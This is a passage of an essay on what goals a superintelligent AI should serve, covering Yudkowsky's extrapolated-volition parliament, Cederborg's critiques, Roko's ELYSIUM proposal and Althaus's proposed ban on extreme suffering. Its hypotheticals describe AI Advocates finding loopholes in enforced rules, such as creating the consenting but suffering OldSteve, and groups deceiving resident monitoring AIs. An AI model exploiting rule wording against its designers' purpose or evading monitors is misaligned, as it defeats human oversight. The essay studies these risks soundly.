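His proposal therefore had neither a conduct rule nor a value rule. His fear of mistakes is a good argument against one programmer drawing up a long list of rights, but a weaker one against a short list of prohibitions that almost every government already accepts. People would lose very little from a ban on slavery that turned out to be unnecessary, while beings created as slaves would lose a great deal without one.

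As a safeguard in the Arbital account, the AI would work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection and use that as a yes-or-no vote on the plan for everyone. If the vote went against the plan, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that, given unchecked power, would lead to unilateral action with no concern for others. The account's defence is that anyone who thinks it acceptable to act unilaterally has no grounds to complain when others do it to them. Rawls made much the same argument about the intolerant sect.

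The fallback is a value rule because it excludes wishes based on what the people who hold them would do with power, regardless of what they have done so far. It is narrower than the value rules a settlement might use, since it excludes only some of a person's wishes. For example, it would still count a man's wishes for his children even if he would enslave his neighbours.

### A lottery that rewards cruelty

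Even well-informed people may want incompatible things. Arbital's answer draws on an imaginary parliament that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 to help people unsure which moral theory is right. In the AI version, every living person has a delegate who knows what that person would want on reflection, and the delegates bargain and vote over what the AI will do. A delegate can give way on minor matters in return for support on more important ones. A minority that cared strongly about animals could protect them this way, as long as most other people did not much mind.

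The delegates bargain as if one of them, picked at random, would decide alone if they failed to agree. No such lottery actually takes place, but bargaining this way protects minorities, because a majority that might lose the lottery has to offer them something instead of ignoring them.

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what goals people should give a powerful AI, noticed that the lottery also helps people who value hurting others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), he imagines a few fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The fanatics would give up a small chance of inflicting the maximum punishment for a near-certainty of inflicting a lesser one. The other delegates dread the maximum so much that they agree to the lesser punishment, which may itself be horrific.

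For example, suppose an ordinary delegate has a 1 per cent chance of winning the lottery, which is worth 100 to her. Another ordinary delegate has a 98 per cent chance of winning, which is worth 50 to her because their wishes partly overlap. A cruel delegate has the remaining 1 per cent chance and would do something worth -10,000 to her. The lottery's expected value to her is 1 + 49 - 100 = -50. She would therefore accept any deal worth more than -50, including one that left her much worse off than having nothing, which is worth 0.

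Now suppose a conduct rule forbids the cruel outcome, so that the worst a cruel winner can do to her is worth 0. The lottery is then worth 1 + 49 + 0 = 50, and she will turn down any deal worth less than that. The cruel delegate still has a seat, a vote and the same chance of winning, but can no longer pressure everyone else into accepting terrible terms.

The rule can help even if it is imperfect. If the delegates thought a cruel winner had a one in ten chance of getting round it, the cruel outcome would be worth -1,000 on average and the lottery 40. If they put the chance at one in two, the lottery would be worth 0.

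Making cruel people rarer protects everyone else only if the harm they can do is limited. If one delegate in a million were cruel, that delegate's outcome would have to be worth about -100 million before an ordinary delegate valued the lottery at -50. A powerful AI might be able to produce an outcome that bad. Even the lesser punishment in Cederborg's example involves creating and tormenting a million billion minds for each heretic.

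Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 note on the Arbital page. He wrote that if 1 per cent of people truly wanted to create a hell for everyone else, and hell were 100 times as bad as heaven is good, they could "steal the entire future". He agreed that this was more than enough reason to abandon the lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably clever enough to carry out his proposal.

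### Repairing the parliament

The obvious repair, replacing the lottery with a majority vote, would let a united 51 per cent do anything it liked to the other 49 per cent, as Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. In ordinary politics, the risk of civil war would deter a majority that only mildly wanted to persecute a minority, but a majority with an all-powerful AI would not face that risk.

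Another fix would keep the lottery but let delegates vote only for changes that leave nobody worse off. Among billions of people, no change would meet that condition. Cederborg (2024), in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature*, shows that two fanatics are enough to rule out every option. Each considers the other a heretic and regards any AI that doesn't punish heretics as an abomination, worse than no AI. Whatever the AI does, at least one of them will consider it a change for the worse.

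Adding up everyone's preferences has a different weakness. People use different scales, so the AI has to rescale their preferences before adding them, and one method gives each person's scores the same overall spread. Cederborg imagines a man who wants exactly one outcome and regards every other as equally worthless. With N possible outcomes, rescaling stretches the gap between his favourite and the rest to about the square root of N, while someone who likes half the outcomes and dislikes the other half has a gap of 2. Eight billion people of the second kind could together count for at most 16 billion against him. He would therefore outvote them all if there were more than about 3 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes, and an AI deciding how to rearrange the world would have far more than that.

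A conduct rule would work better than any of these repairs because it removes only the worst outcomes and leaves the delegates free to bargain over the rest. It would not require the fanatics' consent, though they would object.

A reader commenting on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argued that the first very advanced AIs will probably follow their operators' instructions and not try to represent humanity. Cederborg replied that the operators could later use such an AI to build one that does. Arbital also treats extrapolated volition as a goal for a second AI, built after a more limited one has removed the immediate danger. A coalition of governments that controlled the first AI might well choose a plan that sounded fair to everyone, and Yudkowsky's experience shows that such a plan can contain a disastrous flaw its designer misses.

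### A separate utopia for everyone

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, regards merging people's incompatible preferences as a particularly difficult part of aligning AI with human values. He proposes avoiding the problem by having an AI give people separate worlds, or personal universes.

Yudkowsky had considered individual worlds in 2004 and rejected them as a starting point. He argued that people who began with a collective decision could later choose to separate, but people who began in separate worlds would have no way to revise the rules between them, so the programmers would have to get those rules permanently right on the first attempt. He also worried that an AI that gave six-month-olds whatever they want might never let them grow into adults, because it is their parents who want them to grow up.

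*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give each person an AI called an Advocate, which would work out what that person wants on reflection and build a utopia to match. ELYSIUM stands for "Extrapolated voLitions Yielding Separate Individualized Utopias for Mankind". People could pool their resources to live together. A few baseline rules would apply everywhere, such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it", and nobody could use a utopia as a weapon against someone else. An Advocate could create new minds to live in a utopia only if those minds would enthusiastically consent to being created.

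ELYSIUM is close to a pure conduct rule. A sadist gets a utopia on the same terms as anyone else, and only certain acts are prohibited. ELYSIUM also removes much of the cruel delegate's bargaining power, because no single winner decides everyone's future. Roko argues that separation would leave little need for policing, since most crime happens between people who live near each other and very few criminals pursue a vendetta across an ocean.

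### Bob, Steve and OldSteve

Cederborg replied in the comments with a counterexample. He assumed that every rule in Roko's text was perfectly enforced.

Bob does not want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world without heretics or suffering. But he believes that an ethical AI has a duty to punish any heretics who exist, and it matters to him that an ethical AI built his utopia. Steve, an ordinary man who lives in his own utopia, is a heretic by Bob's standards. Bob's Advocate, which carries out Bob's considered wishes, therefore tries to punish Steve.

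The Advocate may not torture anyone or create a mind that would not consent to exist. So it looks for a mind that would consent and would then suffer terribly without anyone torturing it. It chooses OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances. OldSteve believes he has a moral duty to be created, so he consents enthusiastically. His own thoughts and feelings then make him miserable.

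Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself but does not share OldSteve's belief in a duty to exist, and he finds OldSteve's creation horrifying. The Advocate can make many copies with slight variations and keep them alive for a very long time. It has punished Steve without touching him or breaking any of the rules.

This strange case relies on a familiar weakness in written rules. The drafters banned torture, which is only one way of causing suffering, and used a test of consent to guard against abuse. The Advocate kept the suffering but changed its cause, and designed a victim who would pass the test. Nozick had seen a similar danger in imagined worlds whose inhabitants want above all to stay, even as slaves.

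### Stronger enforcers, and Advocates who have never heard of Steve

Roko first answered that loopholes matter only if the Advocates are much more capable than the AIs that check for aggression, and he saw no reason why they would be. Cederborg pointed out that he had already assumed perfect enforcement. Even a flawless enforcer would let the Advocate create OldSteve, because those particular rules don't forbid it.

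Roko then suggested that AIs could help negotiate better rules when ELYSIUM was set up. But Roko conceded that the systems serving individuals and the systems restraining them would work against each other, as citizens and police do now, and had no fully satisfactory answer to this.

One of Roko's ideas was a kind of simulated war in which anyone who objected to something in another utopia could stop it by giving up as many resources as it used. Both sides' resources would then be destroyed, which would give them good reason to negotiate. Cederborg showed that ten people with equal shares and modest needs could destroy the entire shares of nine people they disliked and still have a tenth of their own resources to live on. Roko replied that the rules should ban threats, but a ban would not stop people who actually want to destroy their neighbours, because they have no need to make threats.

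Roko also proposed a "cosmic block", which would let people hide their utopias from others except for a few fixed tests, such as whether torture was taking place. This could make matters worse, because a test for torture would not detect what was happening to OldSteve, and Steve could not object to something he never learned about.

The stronger form of the block would delete Steve from Bob's memory, so that Bob's Advocate never knew he existed. Cederborg doubted that this would work. Bob would have to forget every conversation he had had about Steve, and perhaps the reasons for some of his friendships and quarrels, which would make it much harder to work out what Bob really wanted. Bob would still believe in punishing heretics, so his Advocate would still look for them. It might find Steve through his effects on other people, or in negotiations over who should live with whom.

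Another problem, which Roko pointed out, is that Bob's Advocate could create an "OldEve", based on someone with a personality much like Steve's, because a desire to hurt one heretic is really a desire to hurt all people of that kind. Deleting Steve from Bob's memory might spare Steve, but OldEve would still suffer.

Roko's most useful suggestion, which got the least attention, was to require informed consent and also test how much of a being's existence is miserable. The test would rule out OldSteve's situation whatever he had agreed to, because it measures what his life is like. It would also distinguish his situation from milder ones that worry Roko, such as a lonely man creating companions to admire him in a volcano lair. If the companions enjoyed their lives, the test would allow this even though he designed those lives around himself, while a ban on slavery might not.

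### Limiting what an AI may want on someone's behalf

Cederborg thinks it is a mistake to create AIs that aim to hurt people and then try to restrain them. He compares this to building an AI that aims to escape from a box and relying on the box to hold it. He would rather control which aims an AI takes on.

His 2023 essay suggests a rule for the parliament. The AI would consider a preference about Steve only if the preference showed concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI considering it. Everyone would have the same protection. The fanatics could still vote on everything else, but the AI would ignore their wish to see heretics punished, so the other delegates would have no reason to offer them concessions. In ELYSIUM, a similar rule would stop Bob's Advocate from aiming to punish Steve.

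The rule could override a nearly unanimous wish. Cederborg imagines that Dave likes to crack his knuckles and everyone else would prefer an AI to make him stop wanting to. They agree about everything else, and nobody has any principles about personal freedom. An AI that does what the group wants will change Dave, but one that gives him a say over wishes about himself will leave him alone.

The rule cannot give people control over everything they care about. If two people have incompatible plans for the same historic monument, for example, at least one will be disappointed. Cederborg claims that some influence over wishes about oneself is necessary for safety, not that it is sufficient.

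His rule is hard to classify as a conduct rule or a value rule. Bob keeps his share, his beliefs and his right to argue for them, and he is not penalised for thinking heretics deserve punishment. But the rule rejects one of his core commitments before anyone has acted on it. States cannot do this with human officials because they cannot choose what officials want. An AI's designers might be able to choose what it wants, and that would be much less intrusive than policing Bob's mind. The UN covenant on civil and political rights protects Bob's freedom of belief but does not entitle him to a powerful machine that shares his beliefs.

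The wording would still cause trouble, because an inquisitor who burns a heretic to save his soul would say he is deeply concerned for the heretic's well-being. Cederborg relies on a common-sense interpretation of such terms, but a sufficiently capable AI might find an interpretation of "well-being" as damaging as the loophole in "torture". The designers would have to get the AI to understand the term as they did.

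The rule also protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults. Suppose an Advocate serves someone who enjoys the suffering of minds unlike anyone who has ever lived. Nobody can veto that wish, because it targets no existing person and its victims do not exist until the Advocate creates them. A settlement would still need a rule against creating beings who would suffer in this way.

### How much the loophole proves

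The OldSteve case gets around a rule that forbids torture only as something one person does to another, but not every rule against torture. Bob's Advocate chose OldSteve's mind because it would suffer and keeps him under its control, which comes close to what the Rome Statute forbids. A human judge who accepted that OldSteve was a person would probably convict, and would give little weight to his having agreed to exist.

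Cederborg's broader argument is harder to answer. Closing every loophole that people can find would not stop an AI that can find others. In 2024 he gave the example of a barrier that prevents anything from affecting what Steve does or experiences. An AI could still hurt minds that Steve cares about and make sure he never finds out. A rule against extreme suffering, whatever its cause, would cover that case too, but an Advocate might design a mind that suffers in a way the rule's definition of suffering misses.

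The number of Advocates makes this worse. If 1 per cent of eight billion people had cruel wishes, 80 million AIs would be looking for ways round the rules. Even if each had a one in a million chance of finding one, about 80 would succeed. A rule that usually held was good enough for the delegates in the parliament, who needed it only to make the lottery less frightening, but someone in OldSteve's position needs one that never fails.

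But the argument assumes that the enforcers apply a fixed text, as a computer program would. Courts, by contrast, ask what a rule is for and what the accused was trying to do, and they can treat a new trick as a breach of an existing rule. An enforcer as capable as the Advocates could do the same. Cederborg rightly objects that an AI able to prevent all bad things would need a definition of what is bad, which Roko's proposal does not supply. But an enforcer of a short list would need to understand only a few of the very worst things, and it could call a halt whenever it was unsure.

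The enforcer would have to be trustworthy. Anyone who can build an AI that understands and cares about the purpose of a ban on torture could probably build Advocates that do not aim to hurt anyone. A designer who cannot control what the enforcer wants is unlikely to be able to control what the Advocates want. Cederborg's method and a conduct rule therefore depend on much the same technical skill, and a settlement could use both. Limits on the Advocates' aims would leave fewer AIs searching for loopholes, and enforcers that consider purposes and results could deal with any that the limits missed.

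The drafters could also reverse the burden of proof for the most dangerous acts. They could forbid Advocates to create any new mind until an outside inspector had approved its design, and then require regular checks on its welfare. Bob's Advocate would have to persuade a suspicious inspector that creating OldSteve was a good idea, instead of finding a gap in a list of prohibited acts. This would cause delays, and inspectors would wrongly refuse some permits, including for minds that would have been glad to exist.

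## A proposed constitutional ban on inflicting extreme suffering

A rule against extreme suffering, whatever its cause, would have stopped Bob's Advocate from creating OldSteve. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), by the researcher David Althaus and his co-authors, proposes a similar rule for the founding charter of the world after advanced AI. It suggests that the most important provision of this "intergalactic constitution" may be universal laws against "deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering upon any sentient being".

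They see the ban as a natural extension of human rights law, and think bodies such as the International Criminal Court could provide a foundation for it. They leave open how anyone would monitor or enforce it between galaxies. They also expect that whoever first builds a superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend will have extraordinary bargaining power over the charter, which means much would depend on what those people wanted.

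The provision regulates conduct, so it would bind both a zealot who tortures heretics and a sadist who has no creed. It protects more victims than the peremptory norms do, since it covers animals and artificial minds if they can feel, but it covers fewer harms and does not mention slavery or killing.

### The believers behind the proposal

Althaus and his co-authors came to the ban by studying ideological fanatics. They define a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of his factual and moral beliefs, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means, including brutal violence. The danger is greatest when these traits occur together. Someone who held Nazi opinions but thought he might be wrong could still change his mind, and someone who hates but will never use violence does much less damage. Strong conviction alone does not make someone a fanatic. Martin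 Luther King, for example, held radical views for his time, but he stayed open to evidence and opposed violence.

By one count, fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest episodes of intentional mass killing since 1800. In the same analysis, an estimated 500 million to 1 billion people today, about 6 to 12 per cent of humanity, could reasonably be called fanatics. The estimate rests mostly on surveys about support for violence and depends heavily on where one draws the line. Officials applying a rule that excludes fanatics for their values would have to draw that line and justify it to as many as a billion people.

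Some readers' objections to the essay are, in effect, arguments for judging acts. One reader pointed out that the Mongols conquered and massacred without needing much ideology. The authors replied that a mere conqueror has no reason to want anyone to suffer forever. That is true, but his victims may still suffer a great deal. Another reader raised the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, in which killers with Western encouragement murdered between 500,000 and 1 million people. The authors accept that the United States bears substantial responsibility for this and other Cold War atrocities, but they blame fanatical anti-communism and say that liberal democracies failed to live up to their own principles. An official who judged countries only by their professed values in 1965 would therefore have found no reason to object to the United States.

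### Why a small share is not a safe one

In the German party cases, judges tolerated a party with vile aims as long as it was too weak to achieve them. Althaus and his co-authors think the weakness of fanatics will not stay reassuring. They count only three authoritarian states that fanatical ideologies clearly govern today (Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan). These states have about 2 per cent of the world's population and 0.5 per cent of its economic output, which limits the damage they can do. But if fanatics controlled just 1 per cent of the accessible universe, they could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

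Suppose the universe could support a trillion times as many minds as now live on Earth. One per cent of it could then support ten billion times the Earth's population. A settlement that confined a murderous sect to that one per cent might still permit more suffering than has occurred in all of history.

The paper treats this middle outcome as quite plausible. Fanatics are more likely to die out than to conquer everyone, it argues, but they might keep a small portion permanently, especially if advanced AI made it easy to crush revolts and hard for outsiders to invade. Even so, the paper rejects the absolutist goal of disempowering fanatics regardless of the consequences, because pursuing it would itself risk war.

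### Whether fanatics should have a say

Some philosophers hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. The obvious way to run it is to give every living person an equal voice. More viewpoints mean more chances to notice a mistake, and people who still disagree at the end can bargain.

Althaus and his co-authors doubt that either benefit extends to fanatics. People certain they already have the truth want to lock it in, and may see any bargain as a betrayal. In 1995 the Jewish extremist Yigal Amir assassinated the Israeli prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, who had been willing to compromise over land Amir considered sacred. Fanatics also tend to object to a very wide range of things other people do, so few arrangements could satisfy both them and everyone else.

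The paper also gives reasons to doubt that extrapolated volition would solve the problem. A fanatic who became more like the person he wished to be might only become more devout and less merciful. A fanatical group also would not need the humility of Yudkowsky's al-Qaeda programmers, since it could steal the technology or adapt someone else's.

This is a serious argument against giving fanatics control of the outcome, but a weaker one against giving them a voice. The authors note that a system of government can give everyone a say while limiting what anyone may do, and their ban would be a limit of this kind. Without it, a fanatical bloc in a common assembly could trade its votes for harmful concessions. Requiring large majorities might help, but it could also let a minority veto things that would be very good for everyone else.

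Some of their other recommendations come closer to a value rule. They want to keep advanced chips and large AI facilities away from fanatical regimes, partly because of what those regimes believe. That may be sensible during a dangerous period with no agreed common rules, but the arguments for it do not automatically support permanently denying such people a share of the future.

### A survey about eternal punishment

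The authors' greatest fear is of people who think that extreme suffering is what the wicked deserve. To find out how common this view is, they surveyed 3,082 adults in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. They kept 1,084 of them, about 35 per cent. The others had failed attention checks, admitted to answering less than honestly, given impossible ages, or contradicted themselves badly about what people deserve. (Someone who thinks that 80 per cent of people deserve extremely happy lives cannot also think that 60 per cent deserve endless pain.)

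The survey included three statements about creating eternal punishment. Respondents counted as "consistent and concerning" on a statement only if they agreed with it, chose "Forever" (the last of 11 options) for how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, and answered that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves such pain forever.

| Statement, in paraphrase | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
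|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should make one for evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system for inflicting endless pain on those who deserve it | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

A person clicking at random would meet all the conditions for a given statement about 4 per cent of the time, since three of the seven points on the scale count as agreement and "Forever" is one option in 11. Random clicking therefore cannot explain the results by itself. But, as the paper acknowledges, a bored respondent who wanted to condemn evil people and picked the harshest answer each time would also have met the conditions.

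They list several other weaknesses. The questions were abstract, the online samples did not represent national populations, and translation may have changed the meaning. Many people answered inconsistently. In Pakistan, 51 per cent agreed that we should create hell, but 25 per cent also chose "Forever", and only 10.5 per cent met all the conditions. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample had passed the initial filters. The data are too poor to give the differences between countries much weight. The overall finding is more reliable, because a stricter filter that left 748 people gave similar though somewhat milder results.

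Agreeing with a survey statement is also much easier than building a torture chamber. For most of history, that difference has protected people from each other's worst opinions. The paper raises the concern that AI could remove this protection by making it as quick to act on a wish as to answer a survey question.

The results support banning the act more strongly than they support excluding the people. Billions of Christians and Muslims belong to religions that teach about hell, but no serious theologian is known to have urged human beings to build one. Most believers would think it blasphemous to take over God's judgment, so they could live under the ban without giving anything up. Screening people for belief in eternal punishment, however, might exclude a large part of humanity to catch the few who would inflict it themselves.

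### Trade between moral views

The settlement would have to offer those few something better than what it took away. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines how far bargaining can satisfy people with different values. In a simple moral trade, Annie, who cares about recycling, agrees to stop littering, and Bob, who cares about litter, agrees to start recycling. Both think the world has improved.

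Far larger trades might be possible once advanced AI exists. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a few utilitarians want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the utilitarians every other galaxy within reach. Each side would get nearly everything it wanted, because the majority has little use for distant galaxies.

Sometimes people do not need to divide the resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. If one group values only bliss and another mainly values wisdom, they could build a society whose members are both blissful and wise. Two groups that worship rival gods resemble each other more closely, but they cannot share resources this way because no act of worship can honour both gods exclusively.

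Trade achieves much less between people whose values are linear in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. Someone who only wants a comfortable life will give up a distant galaxy for very little, but someone who wants as many shrines as possible values every galaxy equally. If his neighbour wants as many laboratories as possible, every galaxy one of them gains is a full loss to the other, unless one building can serve as both shrine and laboratory.

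MacAskill expects this problem to grow as people get richer. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, his summary of the longer essay, he points out that once people have satisfied their modest wants, their remaining wants may be the linear ones. These need not be noble, since a person could want to collect galaxies the way others collect stamps.

A doctrine that values the forbidden act is in a worse position than any of these. If one group wants heretics to suffer and the heretics want to be happy, the two groups can't both get what they want. An adherent who mainly wants to watch sinners burn might accept pictures of burning in which nobody suffers. But an adherent who cares whether the sinners really suffer would not be satisfied by pictures, and might resent the offer. Althaus and his co-authors cite research suggesting that attempts to bargain over sacred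 values can backfire.

### What a restricted share is worth

Two hypothetical sects, the Gardeners and the Punishers, each want to control everything. Full control with no rules is worth 100 to either sect, and value is proportional to resources, so an unrestricted share of 1 per cent is worth 1.

Under the ban, the Gardeners, who mostly want gardens but also like to torture trespassers, can still get 90 per cent of the value they would otherwise get from any given resources. The Punishers, who mostly want to torment heretics, can get only 10 per cent. Each sect can accept 1 per cent of all resources in return for keeping the rules, or try to seize everything by force, with a 0.5 per cent chance of success. A sect that fights and loses ends up with no resources, but fighting has no other downside.

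| | Value of the lawful share | Value of fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gardeners | 90% of 1 = 0.9 | 0.5% of 100 = 0.5 |
| Punishers | 10% of 1 = 0.1 | 0.5% of 100 = 0.5 |

The drafters offer both sects the same territory on the same terms, but the offer is worth only a ninth as much to the Punishers as to the Gardeners. The Gardeners accept and the Punishers fight, because formally equal terms do not give everyone an equal reason to cooperate.

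It would be safer for the drafters to reduce the Punishers' chance of winning a war than to offer them a larger lawful share in return for cooperation. If that chance were below 0.1 per cent, even the Punishers would do better by accepting the ban than by fighting. Their lawful share, by contrast, would have to exceed 5 per cent of everything before it was worth more to them than fighting, and five times the territory might well improve their chance of winning. Other sects would also notice that cruelty had earned the Punishers a larger share.

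Deterrence would work only if the people it was aimed at knew how poor their chances of winning were. In 2014 Islamic State, with perhaps tens of thousands of fighters and a budget of around $2 billion, took on a coalition backed by the United States, which spent hundreds of billions on its armed forces. A sect that expects God to intervene may put its chances at 50 per cent when they are close to zero. Such people are hard to deter, so the drafters may have to rely on being able to defeat them.

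The result also depends heavily on the assumption that value is proportional to resources. Suppose that quadrupling a sect's resources only doubled their value to the sect. One per cent of everything would then be worth 10 without restrictions, and the Punishers' lawful share would be worth 1. They would accept it, since fighting would still be worth 0.5. Many ugly creeds may be like this, because their adherents want respect, security and a place of their own more than the whole universe. The drafters should find out whether a creed is like this before assuming that forbidding its aim will lead to war.

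The sect might also accept the share while waiting to become strong enough to fight, as a small party can under a lenient constitution. The example assumes that the sect chooses only once, with fixed odds of winning. If the Punishers could double their chance of winning every century, an offer that kept them peaceful at first would eventually fail, unless the settlement also limited their military power.

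### Threats

A group can also gain by threatening a forbidden act it has no desire to commit. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many of them unless Bob hands over resources. If he gives in, he has less to spend on what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer and nobody gains.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that threats could ruin an otherwise good future. On many moral views, bad things count for more than good ones, and some may take fewer resources to produce. If so, carrying out threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of resources. Both authors admit that they have not studied the subject closely and that little about it is public, partly because writing about threats may encourage them.

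A ban on inflicting extreme suffering would help much as a conduct rule helped the delegates in the AI parliament. If the enforcers can stop Alice from tormenting animals, Bob doesn't need to worry about her.

The ban also removes the need to judge whether an offer to refrain from punishment is a trade or extortion. Suppose the Punishers offer to leave heretics alone in return for extra resources. If they sincerely want to punish heretics and would otherwise do it, this is arguably a moral trade that benefits both sides. If they took up the cause to get the resources, it is extortion. Outsiders would struggle to tell the difference, especially if people could use technology to rewrite their own values and make the wish sincere. Under the ban, nobody may torment heretics, so nobody can demand resources for refraining. Sincere Punishers lose some bargaining power, but they could have it only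 at their victims' expense.

The ban would leave many threats possible because they involve no extreme pain. Alice could threaten to flatten a forest that Bob loves, or to burn his holy books. Althaus and his co-authors would extend their principle to cover some of these threats. The charter would stop fanatics from doing what others find abhorrent, and would also stop others from gratuitously doing what fanatics find abhorrent, unless there were very strong reasons. This might persuade some hostile groups to sign. But a Punisher may find a happy heretic more abhorrent than a burnt book. The drafters would have to protect the book and ignore the complaint about the heretic, and it seems hard to do this without judging the Punisher's values.

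### Inspecting a defended territory

The ban is little use unless outsiders can find out what happens inside a share and stop it. North Korea runs political prison camps, and its economy of roughly $30 billion a year is a tiny fraction of its enemies'. Yet no one invades, partly because the government can threaten enormous damage in return. Althaus and his co-authors think defence may become even easier after advanced AI, or across the distances of space, so that a group with 1 per cent of resources could hold off everyone else.

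They also doubt that outsiders would always want to intervene. The United States entered the Second World War only in late 1941, and might have stayed out longer if Japan had not attacked it. Respect for sovereignty usually keeps the peace, but it also gives governments a reason not to intervene. The victims could not be expected to free themselves either. Foreign armies brought down the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, while Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. None of these regimes had AI to watch its subjects, which could make revolt even harder.

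Inspectors would face a harder task than those who look for camps today. A camp needs fences, guards and food deliveries, some of which satellites can photograph, but a million artificial minds could suffer in a data centre that looked like any other. The nearest precedent is the control of uranium, which governments began to restrict and monitor in the 1940s. Only nine states now have nuclear weapons. Inspectors could track advanced chips in a similar way to learn how much computing a group could do, but they would have to examine the programs to find out whether anyone was suffering.

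Suppose, in the earlier example, that neither sect can win a war but each can secretly break the ban on its own territory. A sect that breaks the ban undetected gets the full value of its share, which is 1, and a sect that is caught loses everything. The Gardeners get 0.9 by obeying, so a detection rate of just over 10 per cent is enough to deter them. The Punishers get only 0.1 by obeying, so inspectors would have to catch more than 90 per cent of violations to deter them. An inspection system designed for ordinary groups would therefore fail to deter the Punishers, the group that most needs watching.

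The calculation also assumes that the enforcers can take away the share. If a group has already built defences that nobody can break, even a perfect inspector could only report the crime. The drafters would therefore need to settle access before any group moved in, and could hold back part of each share until the inspectors had proved they could get in.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable. If they are right, each territory might have a resident AI that checked every program for extreme suffering, stopped any it found, and reported nothing else. Groups that obeyed the ban would keep their privacy, and the AI would already be in place to help victims. Much would depend on whether a group with capable AI of its own could deceive the resident one. The system would also be able to shut down any computer in the universe, so anyone who could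 change its instructions would have more power than any fanatic.

### Wrongs that do not hurt

Several acts prohibited by the listed peremptory norms need not involve extreme suffering. A government could commit genocide by killing a whole people painlessly in their sleep, or by preventing births with a drug that nobody noticed. A ban on inflicting extreme suffering would forbid neither, so the drafters should add it to the existing norms rather than replace them.

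The ban's wording leaves other gaps. It covers only "involuntary" suffering, so it would permit the suffering of OldSteve, whom Bob's Advocate designed to consent. The drafters could drop the word and make a narrow exception for people who accept pain for their own purposes, such as athletes and patients, provided nobody designed them to accept it.

The word "deliberately" raises a different problem, because it may leave out suffering caused as a side effect. A farmer who keeps animals in terrible conditions usually wants cheap meat, not suffering. One reader asked the authors why they worried about ideologues when wild animals already suffer on a vastly greater scale. They replied that people who love nature do not want the suffering for its own sake, and would probably let others remove it if the forests stayed as they were. This is a good reason to expect trade to work better with nature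 lovers than with Punishers, but it does little for the animals if the trade never happens. A charter could cover them by also forbidding people to knowingly cause extreme suffering.

Contented servitude is the hardest case. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people will be able to design digital beings that never complain and genuinely enjoy serving, and that this might still be wrong. The ban does not apply because these beings do not suffer. A prohibition on owning sentient beings would cover many such arrangements, as well as the ownership of Nozick's contented slaves, but not servants who are legally free and have been built never to want anything but to serve.

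Past reforms offer little help. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that oppressed groups won much of the moral progress of recent centuries by protesting, striking and persuading others. A being designed to be content will never do any of that, so its silence is not evidence of either good treatment or mistreatment. If its life is as good as it seems, a ban would prevent a great many happy lives.

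Lengthening the list of forbidden acts can also turn a peaceful sect into an enemy. Suppose the drafters added bans on designing contented servants and on several other practices that most people find distasteful, and that the Gardeners relied on those practices. If the Gardeners could now get only 40 per cent of the value of their share, the lawful offer would be worth 0.4 to them, less than the 0.5 they expect from fighting.

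Majorities may not notice this drawback, because they tend to ban things they do not want themselves. In his summary, MacAskill compares this to rich countries' laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which someone who values only pleasure might regard as a ban on the best goods money can buy. A future majority could likewise outlaw the one thing a minority wanted its share of the future for.

The case for a permanent ban is much stronger for extreme suffering than for contented servitude. Almost every view condemns extreme suffering, and victims may suffer terribly while they wait for the law to change. People who disagree about contented servitude could start with rules they can revise. For example, they might limit how many contented servants anyone could make until they better understood what such lives were like.
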